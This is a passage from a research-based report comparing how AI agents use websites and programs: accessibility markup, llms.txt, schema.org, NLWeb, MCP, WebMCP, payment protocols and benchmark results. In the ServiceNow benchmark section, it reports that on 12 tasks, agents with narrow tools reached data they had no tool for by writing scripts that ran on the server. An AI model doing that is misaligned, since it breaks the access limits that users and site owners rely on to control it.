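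*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested small open models on three sites, each built in six designs, and found that they also did better with text. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 23.0% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 0.6% with plain screenshots. Poor clicking is unlikely to explain such a low score, since the same model hit about half the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so something else in the set-up may have been wrong. The results with numbered screenshots are more informative. They ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the design, while those with the tree stayed between 19.4% and 27.5%.

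None of these studies tested a model that clicks as accurately as GPT-6 Astra. Reading the code saves an agent from finding the right pixel, which helps less when the model already hits 93% of small targets. Screenshots would probably do better in a new comparison.

### Does accessible markup help agents?

Google's advice to site owners is mostly old accessibility advice. Kulikowski and More recommend real `<button>` and `<a>` elements instead of scripted divs. If a developer has to use a div, it should have an explicit role, and each form label should be linked to its field. They also recommend a stable layout and, for agents that support them, tools that the page registers. They say all of this makes sites better for people too.

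Many developers haven't followed the old advice. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined the Android apps in two datasets that researchers use to train and test agents. In the 2024 dataset, 57.3% of the elements that needed a description had one. Input controls, such as text fields and checkboxes, had the lowest rate, at 27.2%, or 31.0% if hint text counts. The overall rate in the 2017 dataset was 17.7%, but the two datasets contain different kinds of apps, so this doesn't show that apps improved. Some of the undescribed images are probably decorative and need no description. Websites may also differ from apps.

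Having AI write websites won't by itself make them accessible. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) reports on 90 websites built by coding agents. Although 80 of them worked perfectly, none was fully accessible, and they had an average of 80 faulty elements each. Giving the agents extra accessibility instructions didn't make any site fully accessible.

Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) ran the most direct experiment on whether better markup helps, in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*. They built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices. Three models, including GPT-4.1, each tried five tasks ten times per version. The models fully succeeded in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary version and 134 of 150 on the improved one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 6.5.

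Besides more labels, the improved shop had a machine-readable copy of the product data, stock figures attached to the buttons, and pages of supporting evidence. Agents improved most at extracting product details (from 23% to 100%) and comparing products (from 17% to 93%), where the extra data probably helped more than the labels did. The experiment is good evidence that a site can be made easier for agents to use, but it only weakly supports the claim that accessibility is the reason.

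Removal tests by Enomoto and colleagues give a rough idea of how much labels contribute. The agent depended on an element's text in 25 of 42 cases from WebLinx, and on an aria-label, the hidden label in the bistro example, in only three. Most controls have visible text and don't need a hidden label. For an icon with no text, the label may be the only clue to its purpose for an agent reading the code.

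Benchmarks may also make poor labelling look less harmful than it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the icons people tapped in recorded tasks were nine points more likely to have a description than the other icons on the same screens. An agent tested on those tasks therefore has better-labelled icons to work with than it would elsewhere in the same apps.

### Where disabled users and agents need different things

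A blind visitor using a screen reader and an agent reading the accessibility tree both need the bistro's button to have a role and a name, but beyond that their needs start to differ.

All 90 AI-written sites failed on colour contrast, which can make text unreadable for someone with poor sight but doesn't affect an agent that reads the tree. If a developer gives the div a role and a name but forgets to make it respond to the keyboard, an agent can still click it, but a person who relies on the keyboard can't use it. Kulikowski and More advise making controls larger than "8 square pixels" so that visual analysis doesn't filter them out. Taken literally, that minimum is less than three pixels by three, which is far too small for a person with a tremor. The product data that probably helped agents in the shop experiment doesn't help a screen reader user unless it also appears on the page.

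Agents that work from screenshots have even less in common with disabled users. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing everyday computer tasks, then gave the same 60 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It completed 78.3% of them in the usual way, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%. A site owner therefore can't assume a page is accessible just because an agent can use it.

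The owner also can't assume that blind customers will simply send an agent. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used a computer-use agent with desktop programs for three weeks. GPT-5 successfully carried out 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. Newer models would probably do better, but a blind user still has more trouble than a sighted user noticing the agent's mistakes, because current agents give little feedback that a screen reader can convey, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out.

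Agent developers can also work around missing labels instead of pressing sites to add them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that some recent agents have switched from the tree to pixels partly because the tree is incomplete. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark, uses screenshots by default to avoid assuming that every program provides clean interface data. As agents get better at reading screenshots, their developers need the labels less, but people who use screen readers still need them just as much.

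## What machine-readable formats are proposed, and how do they work?

An agent that reads screenshots or accessibility trees is still using a page designed for people. In June 2025, Lù and colleagues argued that researchers should help design a separate interface for agents, which they called an Agentic Web Interface. Several older and newer formats do parts of this job, some by giving agents text or data to read and others by letting them act.

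### The Agentic Web Interface

Part of the argument is about cost. Lù and colleagues estimate that reading a million-token DOM at each of 20 steps would cost about $40, at $2 per million input tokens. That is an extreme case. A typical page has 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which would cost 40 cents to $4 over the same 20 steps.

They also worry about redesigns. Rewriting a site's code in a newer framework can break agents that read the DOM, even if the page looks the same. Agents that use screenshots may have trouble when the look changes, even if the code doesn't.

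In their view, existing APIs don't solve the problem because they offer agents fewer actions, and an agent with a powerful API key may bypass safeguards such as password prompts and two-factor authentication.

Lù and colleagues set out six principles. The new interface should be:

- standardised, so that an action works the same way on different sites
- human-centric, so that a user can pause the agent or change the task partway through
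- safe, with access controls and defences against hostile agents and content
- economical to read, with enough information for the task and little else
- efficient to host
- easy for developers to add to an existing site.

They also suggest that an agent looking through a photo gallery could receive small images first, instead of more than 100 megabytes of full-size ones. A busy site could make agents queue so that human visitors don't have to wait. Sites could also keep card details from agents and require the user's confirmation before an agent deletes an account.

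The researchers deliberately offered no prototype, so the paper is more useful as a checklist than as a design. The hardest item to achieve is probably the standard set of actions, because thousands of restaurants and booking companies would have to agree on what "book a table" requires.

### Formats for reading

Four formats help an agent find out what a site contains:

| Format | What the site publishes | What the agent requests | What it saves |
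|---|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | a short index of useful pages | `/llms.txt`, then the pages it needs | searching through menus and irrelevant pages |
| Markdown | a plain-text version of each page | the usual address, with a stated preference for Markdown | tokens for layout code |
| schema.org | labelled facts inside the page's HTML | the ordinary page | working out what a number or date refers to |
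| NLWeb | a service that answers questions about the site | a question, sent to `/ask` | opening and reading several pages |

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. The file uses Markdown, a way of writing headings, lists and links with ordinary punctuation. The bistro's might look like this:

```
# Le Petit Bistro
> French restaurant with a terrace, open Tuesday to Sunday.

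## Visiting
- [Menu](/menu.md): dishes, prices and allergens
- [Bookings](/bookings.md): group sizes and deposits

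## Optional
- [History](/history.md): the building and its owners
```

A program can skip the links under "Optional" if the model has little room left for text. The file serves a different purpose from robots.txt, in which site owners state which pages crawlers may fetch. Someone has to keep the index up to date, and it helps only if agents look for it.

Howard also suggested putting a Markdown copy of each page at the same address with ".md" added. A server can instead use content negotiation, an old web feature that lets a program state which format it prefers. The agent adds `Accept: text/markdown` to its request and receives Markdown, while a person's browser still gets HTML from the same address.

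Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for many websites, began offering automatic conversion of HTML pages to Markdown in February 2026. The blog post announcing the feature took 16,180 tokens as HTML and 3,150 as Markdown, about 80% fewer. A blog post is a favourable case because nearly everything useful in it is text. A bistro's menu would also convert well, but its booking form would lose its working controls.

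schema.org is much older. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for labelling facts on web pages, mainly for search engines. Part of the bistro's entry could be:

```
"@type": "Restaurant",
"name": "Le Petit Bistro",
"servesCuisine": "French",
"acceptsReservations": true,
"openingHours": "Tu-Su 18:00-23:00"
```

A property such as "openingHours" has the same definition on every site, so schema.org already provides the standardisation that Lù and colleagues want, at least for facts. The schema.org block saves tokens only if the agent's program extracts it before the model reads the page. Visitors don't see the block, so an owner who changes the opening hours on the page may forget to change them in the block.

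The vocabulary also covers actions. A "ReserveAction" can give a web address for making reservations, but the bistro still needs a service there that a program can use.

Microsoft introduced NLWeb in May 2025. R. V. Guha, who started the project, had earlier helped create schema.org. To use it, a site owner loads existing schema.org data or news feeds into a database that can search by meaning. An agent can then send a question, such as "Which main courses are vegetarian?" The server finds likely matches, has a language model rank them, and returns each with its name, link, score and original data. It can also return a written answer.

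The agent has less to read, but the site owner pays to run a model for every question. For prices or allergens, the list is safer than the written answer because its entries come from the site's own data, while a model could misstate that data when summarising it.

### MCP: tools on a server

Booking a table changes the bistro's records, so the agent needs a way to act as well as read. The bistro's developers could offer a booking tool through an MCP server at a fixed address. A client in the AI application sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which defines the values the tool accepts.

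When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a second kind of request:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_table",
    "arguments": {
      "date": "2026-12-11",
      "time": "19:30",
      "guests": 4
    }
  }
}
```

The server makes the booking and returns a result for the model to read. The messages follow JSON-RPC, an existing format for calling a function in another program. A server can also offer reusable instructions, called prompts, and resources such as documents.

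An MCP server doesn't need an open web page, so even a scheduled job can call it (Tiwari, *WebMCP in 2026*, 2026). But the owner has to run the server and arrange a way for users to sign in.

Lù and colleagues say MCP falls short of their proposal because each server defines its own tools. In May 2025, GitHub's tool for reading a file required the names of the repository and its owner, while GitLab's could require a project ID. A model that could use one tool correctly might therefore fail with the other.

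They also object that the protocol is stateless, meaning it doesn't keep track of earlier requests. An agent that has a list of white shoes and wants it sorted by price has to request the list again. Tiwari describes the transport in the July 2026 version as stateless too. A server can reduce the problem by returning a short ID for a basket or booking, which the agent includes in later calls.

### WebMCP: tools in an open page

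*WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and Google, would let agents use the code that most businesses already have behind their websites. A page registers its own JavaScript functions as tools, and an agent in the browser can then call them without a separate MCP server.

The example below follows Chrome's documentation of 26 November 2026, by Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*. It leaves out the diner's name and phone number to save space:

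```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_table",
  description: "Request a table at Le Petit Bistro.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      date: { type: "string", description: "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      time: { type: "string", description: "24-hour, HH:MM" },
      guests: { type: "integer", minimum: 1, maximum: 6 }
    },
    required: ["date", "time", "guests"]
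  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async ({ date, time, guests }) => {
    return await requestTable(date, time, guests);
  }
});
```

The model uses the description to decide whether the tool fits the request, and the input schema to write the values. The function under `execute` here calls `requestTable`, which the page's own button already uses.

A script can call the tool directly, which lets developers test it without a model:

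```
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === "book_table");

await document.modelContext.executeTool(tool, {
  date: "2026-12-11", time: "19:30", guests: 4
});
```

With an agent, the process has five steps:

1. The agent opens the bistro's page, and the page's scripts register the tools.
2. The browser gives the model the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas.
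3. The model chooses `book_table` and writes the values.
4. The browser runs the function in the page. It may ask the diner to confirm first.
5. The model receives the result, and the page can show the new booking.

In Google's Gemini in Chrome, step 2 happens on every turn, according to the 25 June minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). A page with dozens of tools therefore adds text to every request, even if the agent uses only one of them.

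### What the agent shares with the user

WebMCP tools run in the page the user has open, so they use the same login, basket and settings. freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) demonstrates this with a small electronics shop. The "Add to cart" button and the agent's `add_to_cart` tool call the same function, so the basket on the screen updates either way.

WebMCP meets some of the aims of Lù and colleagues, because the page keeps track of the task and the user can watch and take over. But like MCP, it doesn't standardise actions across sites. One restaurant can name its tool `book_table` and another `make_reservation`, with different inputs.

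Repeating a tool call can do harm, just as repeating a click can. Each call to the shop's `add_to_cart` adds another item, so a tool that sets the quantity to one is safer to repeat. The bistro's developer could reject a second booking request with the same name, date and time.

Developers can attach hints to a tool. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as a menu search. `untrustedContentHint` marks results that may include text from strangers, such as reviews. `consequentialHint` marks actions that are significant or hard to reverse, so that the browser can ask for confirmation. freshman.tech warns that nothing in WebMCP forces an agent to respect these hints.

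The tools disappear when the user closes or leaves the page. An agent also has to visit a site to find out whether it has any tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). To compare available tables at ten restaurants, it would have to open ten pages, although it probably wouldn't have to click through the calendar on each one.

An agent may open those pages in a browser with no visible window. In May 2026, Chrome for Developers ruled out calling tools that way. By October, it acknowledged in its documentation that this might work, but WebMCP is still mainly for a local browser with a person present. According to Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, Cloudflare already calls tools this way, using a remote browser in the cloud.

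Rowe also describes a way to use one set of tools through both MCP and WebMCP. A small script in the page fetches the list of tools from the site's MCP server and registers each one with WebMCP. When an agent calls one, the script sends a `tools/call` request to the server using the visitor's existing session.

If an outside company supplies the bistro's booking widget in an embedded frame, the widget can't register tools by default. The bistro has to allow it by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame, and the outside company still has to write the tool.

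### When the options change

A fixed tool definition can go out of date while the page is open. If the bistro lists its free times in the input schema and another diner books the 7:30 table, the model may still choose that time. The page could remove the tool and register it again with a new list, or it could offer a separate read-only tool that looks up free tables when the agent calls it.

The group developing WebMCP discussed this problem in June. One example was a music player whose "remove from queue" tool makes no sense when the queue is empty. Some participants wanted a way to update a tool without registering it again, partly because changing a definition can force the model to reprocess text it had already stored. The group decided to design updates only for the parts of a tool that the model doesn't receive, and to wait for evidence that more is needed.

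Pages can also be slow to register their tools. From Chrome 160, a page can signal that it is still registering them, and agents will wait up to ten seconds before reading the list. This is a small version of the waiting problem described earlier, but here the agent doesn't have to guess from a screenshot whether the page is ready.

### Turning a form into a tool

A developer can create a simple tool without writing JavaScript. In the declarative version of WebMCP, which Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, document for Chrome, two extra attributes turn an ordinary form into a tool:

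```
<form toolname="book_table"
      tooldescription="Request a table at Le Petit Bistro">

  <label for="date">Date</label>
  <input type="date" id="date" name="date" required>

  <label for="guests">Guests</label>
  <select id="guests" name="guests" required>
    <option>2</option>
    <option>4</option>
    <option>6</option>
  </select>

  <button>Request reservation</button>
</form>
```

The browser builds the input schema from the form's fields. A field's options become its permitted values, and its label becomes its description. A developer who has labelled the form properly for screen readers has therefore written much of what the schema needs.

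When the agent calls the tool, the browser fills in the visible form and outlines it. By default, the diner checks the details and presses the button. Adding the attribute `toolautosubmit` lets the agent submit the form too. Hora's similar restaurant form in *Build declarative WebMCP tools with HTML form attributes* includes this attribute, so an agent could book a table without anyone checking the date. This may be acceptable for a request that the restaurant can cancel, but a form that takes a deposit should probably omit the attribute.

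The page can detect that an agent submitted the form and send back a result. If the date is invalid, the page can send the agent an error message, so the agent doesn't have to look for red text in a new screenshot.

### How the draft changed

WebMCP changed several times in its first 16 months, and code for one version often needed changes for the next:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The first proposal appears. Early versions put the feature at `window.agent`. |
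| February 2026 | The feature is at `navigator.modelContext`, and Chrome has an early preview. |
| March 2026 | The draft drops `provideContext()`, which registered all of a page's tools at once. |
| Mid-2026 | The feature moves to `document.modelContext`. |
| August 2026 | The group agrees to add a label for tools that are only for debugging. |
| September 2026 | The draft lets scripts pass values to `executeTool()` as an object. Chrome still requires a text string. |
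| November 2026 | Chrome's documentation also uses an object. |

Patrick Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, describes the early names. The minutes for 20 August in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) record the debugging label, and freshman.tech describes the September mismatch over `executeTool()`. Tiwari covers the removal of `provideContext()` and says the move from `navigator` to `document` happened in July, but specification.website, a guide for web developers, already listed the new location in May. The location changed because tools belong to a particular page, while `navigator` represents the browser.

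Di Maio told a W3C mailing list that the 27 February draft had no text for any of its four core methods and only a note to fill in the security section later. Chrome's documentation has since become much more detailed, but the draft still has gaps. In one earlier version, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the section on forms was "entirely a TODO". Lumar's *WebMCP*, a company guide based on the 24 November draft, says the draft no longer specifies the form version. A developer who adds form attributes therefore relies on Chrome's documentation.

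WebMCP also uses less of MCP than its name suggests. Brosset divides MCP into three layers: the tools and other items available, the messages about them, and the method of sending those messages. WebMCP adopts only the idea of a tool, and the browser handles the rest. W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, has suggested a plainer name such as "Tools".

### Better HTML or a separate layer?

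Some members of that group asked why agents need separate tools if developers could describe the page better in HTML. In its interim comments of 26 October, in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the group warns that tools could offer functions that people and screen readers can't reach. At worst, some sites might stop working for people who use a mouse or keyboard. Some members also fear that site owners would have less reason to write accessible pages, and want the form version finished first.

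Dominic Farolino of Google replied that many tasks, such as adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't fit a form. Yoav Weiss, who is adding WebMCP to Shopify storefronts, doubts that a standard could name every useful action in advance. Idan Levin, whose company published a WebMCP benchmark, argued that HTML detailed enough to describe every action, with its inputs and effects, would itself be a tool layer.

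Levin's argument is convincing for a picture editor but less so for the bistro, whose form already contains nearly everything the tool needs. Marcos Cáceres, a member of the architecture group, described a demonstration in which the developer had written limits on values into the tool's instructions, although HTML can already set a minimum and maximum. The browser can apply a limit set in the form to diners and agents alike, whereas a model may ignore one that appears only in the instructions.

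The disagreement had narrowed a little by August. In W3C's minutes for 20 August, the chair described richer HTML as a separate problem that complements WebMCP. A site could use forms for simple tasks and scripted tools for the rest.

### Identity and payment

Suppose the bistro requires a 40-euro deposit for large groups. Before accepting it from an agent, the bistro needs to know who the agent represents and whether that person agreed to pay.

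With WebMCP, the agent uses the customer's browser session, so the site can already identify the customer. It may not be able to identify the agent, and Weiss suggested at the August meeting that sites might need something like the text browsers use to identify themselves. MCP servers can use OAuth, a sign-in system that gives a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets websites identify agents. The company running the agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows which company sent the request, but it doesn't prove that a customer asked for it.

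Payment protocols deal with the customer's consent and the transfer of money in different ways:

- In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, the agent can give the seller a payment token with limits on who may use it and how much they may charge. The agent doesn't have to hand over the card number.
- Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses signed records called mandates. A mandate can state what the agent may buy and at what price, so the seller and payment company have evidence of the customer's permission.
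- x402, which Coinbase introduced in 2025, suits small payments between programs. The server replies to a request with a price and the web's "402 Payment Required" code, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment.

These protocols don't replace the booking tool. The agent still has to choose the right restaurant, date and number of guests before it pays.

### What the formats leave out

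Many choices depend on how something looks. The bistro's tool can accept "terrace" as a seating area, but a diner who wants a pretty spot to propose needs a person or a model to look at the photographs.

Walderman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer wants a dress for a cocktail-attire wedding. The shop's tool returns each dress's description, price and image file. The agent doesn't have to use the shop's filters, but it still has to fetch the images and judge which dresses suit the occasion. The 2025 proposal also lists image handling as an unsolved problem.

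A site can instead leave the judgement to its own AI. In another of their examples, a design program offers an `editDesign` tool that accepts instructions in ordinary English, such as a request to make the title red. The agent doesn't have to find the colour menu, but it depends on the site's model to interpret the request correctly and produce something that looks right.

A tool's name can be ambiguous too. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of a tool named `finalizeCart`, which could show the basket for review or complete the purchase. A customer who only wanted to see the total might end up buying everything in the basket. The architecture group adds that a small model may not understand the language the developer wrote the description in.

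Owners can also leave out functions on purpose. The freshman.tech shop has a tool that opens the checkout page but none that places the order, so a person makes the final decision. This works only if the agent is limited to tools. Under WebMCP, an agent may still be able to use the page directly and click the "Place order" button at checkout.

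## How much do agents gain when they can call tools instead?

Agents that call tools usually finish sooner and cost less than agents that work through a page or a screen, but they don't always finish more tasks. That depends mainly on whether the tools can do everything the tasks require, and in several tests the tools couldn't.

### Four ways into the same shops

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four online shops with 4,421 product offers taken from the real web. They gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest suitable console, or checking out. Agents could reach the shops in four ways:

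- **HTML:** the agent read the accessibility tree of the ordinary pages, and clicked and typed.
- **Retrieval:** the agent searched one index of text collected from all four shops.
- **MCP:** each shop offered its own tools, with its own names and result formats.
- **NLWeb:** each shop answered questions in the shared schema.org format.

Outside the HTML version, agents also had functions for filling the basket and paying. These are the averages for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4:

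| Interface | Tasks completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Retrieval | 68% | 0.77 | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

A partly correct list of product offers gets partial credit under F1, but each missing or wrong offer lowers the score. The HTML agent was slow largely because it needed about 23 steps per task, many of them to find and fill in search boxes.

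The retrieval, MCP and NLWeb agents could also search by meaning, while the HTML agent had only each shop's ordinary text search. A shop could offer search by meaning to its human visitors too, so some of the gain comes from better search rather than from tools. The HTML agent received no screenshots, because they had lowered its scores in earlier tests, so the experiment compares tools only with page text.

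The gain in accuracy nearly disappeared when requests were vague. On those tasks, agents using HTML had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for retrieval, 0.59 for MCP and 0.66 for NLWeb. With GPT-5, the HTML agent completed 75% of the tasks that involved finding the cheapest product, more than any other combination of model and interface. GPT-4.1 completed every basket and checkout task using HTML but only 73% using MCP.

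MCP and NLWeb used the same kind of search, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a common format helps. NLWeb used half as many tokens, and its task completion rate was two percentage points higher. Here, the standardisation that Lù and colleagues asked for mainly reduced how much the agents had to read. Steiner and colleagues reviewed the mistakes made by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the MCP and NLWeb agents often returned products that were too expensive or didn't meet the requirements, even though the tools had supplied the relevant data.

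### Desktop programs without the screen

An agent can also operate many desktop programs by typing commands on a command line instead of clicking. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ways on 343 tasks in 14 programs. The model completed 73.0% through the screen, taking 622 seconds on average, and 67.2% through the command line, taking 141 seconds. The lower command-line score is surprising because the researchers had already removed programs that didn't suit the command line.

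*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter comparison, with 440 tasks in 18 programs. Screen agents and command-line agents got the same instructions, starting files and automatic checks. The screen agents could use only the pointer and keyboard. The command-line agents could make changes only through "skills", ready-made commands for each program from a project called CLI-Anything, and couldn't edit files directly.

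| Agent | Tasks passed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 59.1% | 456 s |
| GPT-5.5, command line with the original skills | 48.2% | 188 s |
| GPT-5.5, command line with repaired skills | 69.3% | 163 s |

The first two rows compare different models, and the newer one used the command line. With the same model in both roles, the gap was much larger. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3% of the tasks from the command line, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 55.9% to 24.3%.

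Most of the trouble came from the skills. The original skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints in the tasks. In a sample of 80 failures by GPT-5.5, the researchers attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. One task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. The screen agents did it through the menus, while the command-line agents had no reliable way to create the labels. But in the diagram program draw.io, the command-line agents created a four-page diagram directly, and the screen agents ran out of steps partway through.

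To estimate how much the gaps hurt performance, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the skills with the code that graded the tasks, then add whatever was missing. The resulting score, 69.3%, is an upper limit, because a developer writing tools for real users can't see the grading code in advance. Even with this advantage, agents did much worse using the command line than using the screen on web tasks (35.3% against 88.2%) and spreadsheets (41.7% against 61.1%).

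In *OpenComputer*, the command-line agent could write scripts as well as use the skills, which may be why Sonnet 4.6 scored much higher there than the 25.2% it got under the stricter rules. The task sets differ, so this is only a guess.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that command-line agents averaged 10.7 steps per phone task and screen agents averaged 18.6. Every command-line agent also had a higher success rate than every screen agent. But the researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour the command line, so the result doesn't show how often command-line agents would do better on ordinary phone tasks.

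### Eighty-three narrow tools or one general one

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) uses 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, three business programs. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which has an interest in agents that can use its software.

The browser agent could read accessibility trees and take screenshots. The MCP agent used public MCP servers for the three programs, without changes. The terminal agent had a command line and a place to store files, and wrote its own requests to the programs' APIs. In a further test, the researchers gave two of the models a single general tool that could send any request to the API. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost:

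| Model | Browser | Public MCP tools | Terminal | One general API tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 73.5%, $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 | not tested |

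Depending on the model, tasks took an average of 106 to 123 seconds in the browser, 53 to 96 in the terminal and 26 to 57 with the MCP tools. The MCP agents were quick partly because they often had no way to continue. One agent was asked to order an iPad from a company catalogue. It found the right item but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead.

The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, but they didn't support 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the 444 tasks that were possible with all three interfaces, the MCP agents completed 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 79% for the browser agents and 73% to 79% for the terminal agents. One reason is that a tool for creating a record might accept only a few of the fields that the API allows.

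A server with more tools did not necessarily let agents do more. Agents completed 56% to 69% of the tasks with the seven tools on ERPNext's server, which could read, create and update almost any kind of record, and 12% to 19% with ServiceNow's 83 narrower tools. The single API tool did about as well as the terminal and cost less than any other option for the same model. An MCP server could offer that tool too, so the low scores are evidence against these sets of tools rather than against MCP itself.

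A general tool also lets an agent do whatever its account permits, including things the user never wanted. A narrow set of tools is supposed to limit this, but on 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents with narrow tools reached data they had no tool for by creating a script that ran on the server.

Smaller models gained more from using the terminal instead of the browser. Qwen-3.6-27B completed 54.5% of the tasks through the terminal and 34.8% through the browser. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 46.1% and 25.0%.

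The agents weren't dependable with any interface. ServiceNow's tasks come in 33 types, each with ten variants that differ in details such as names and values. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all ten variants for 41% of the types through the terminal and 48% through the browser. With the MCP tools, none of the four models completed all ten for any type.

### Two tests by companies with an interest in the result

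Reflex makes a framework for building web applications, with a plugin that creates API endpoints from an application's existing code. In Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, Claude Sonnet was given one task in an admin panel: find a certain customer's latest pending order, accept the customer's pending reviews and mark the order as delivered.

With API tools, the model did this in eight calls. Working from screenshots, it accepted one of the four reviews and never reached the other three, which were further down the page. Reflex then gave the screenshot agent a 14-step walkthrough that named the menus and fields to use, and it succeeded:

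| | Screenshots, with walkthrough | API tools |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 | 5 |
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 |
| Input tokens | 551,000 | 12,000 |
| Output tokens | 38,000 | 900 |
| Time | 1,003 s | 20 s |

At the prices that Steiner and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4, a run would cost about $2.22 with screenshots and five cents with the tools. The input tokens alone account for the "45x" in the title.

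One task can't support a general figure like that, and Reflex had a reason to choose a task that suits an API. The screenshot agent's input also ranged from 407,000 to 751,000 tokens in only three runs. In the timing tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than half as many turns when it could send several actions at once, so Reflex goes too far in arguing that the interface sets the number of steps and better models won't reduce it. But the missed reviews are a realistic failure. The API's reply included the total number of pages, while the screenshot agent had to notice that there was more to see.

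The other test, nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), is much broader, with 49 tasks on eight sites, including a shop, a booking system and an invoicing program. nekuda is a start-up that works on payments for AI agents, so it benefits if sites become easier for agents to use.

According to the summary, each of ten methods was run three times on 49 tasks, for a total of 2,352 runs. Ten methods would give only 1,470 runs, but the total is correct because six of them combine two configurations, which makes 16 configurations in all (16 × 49 × 3 = 2,352). The detailed results confirm this, with 294 runs for each of those six methods and 147 for each of the other four.

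The headline is that WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the other methods, at a third to an eleventh of the cost. Comparing methods from the same model family gives a clearer picture of WebMCP against screenshots:

| Model family | Success, screenshots → WebMCP | Median tokens | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 91% → 97% | 16,315 → 2,584 | $0.038 → $0.005 | 23 s → 7 s |
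| Gemini | 88% → 98% | 23,857 → 4,453 | $0.020 → $0.004 | 34 s → 7 s |
| Claude | 86% → 98% | 46,347 → 4,504 | $0.108 → $0.011 | 45 s → 8 s |

The savings were larger on longer tasks. On questions that took one or two steps, the WebMCP methods were 6 times cheaper and 3.2 times faster than the other methods. On purchases and bookings of eight steps or more, they were 11.7 times cheaper and 8.5 times faster.

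Two questions about which services a studio offers account for about a third of the screenshot agents' failures. Those agents failed 29 of 30 attempts at them, while agents that read the accessibility tree answered both correctly every time. Perhaps the services were in a drop-down list that didn't appear in the screenshots, a problem Han's WebFovea also had.

The WebMCP agents similarly failed all 21 attempts to buy a T-shirt as a guest, which accounted for all but four of their 25 failures in the benchmark. GPT and Gemini completed the same purchase from screenshots in all nine attempts. Because five different methods failed at the same point, the most likely cause is a missing or broken checkout tool. The 97% average hides this failure on a task that a shop owner would care about more than most.

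### Who wrote the tools?

In nearly all of these tests, someone wrote tools for a site or program and then had agents use them. If that person knows the tasks, the tools will probably suit those tasks unusually well. The repaired desktop skills are the clearest example. WindTunnel's test data includes an event called the "WebMCP Community Workshop", so its developers evidently prepared the sites with tool use in mind.

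Tools that already exist are a fairer test. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five models APIs that people had written for the websites in WebArena, the test of web tasks described earlier. All five improved by 12 to 20 percentage points, with GPT-5 rising from 36.5% to 49.9%.

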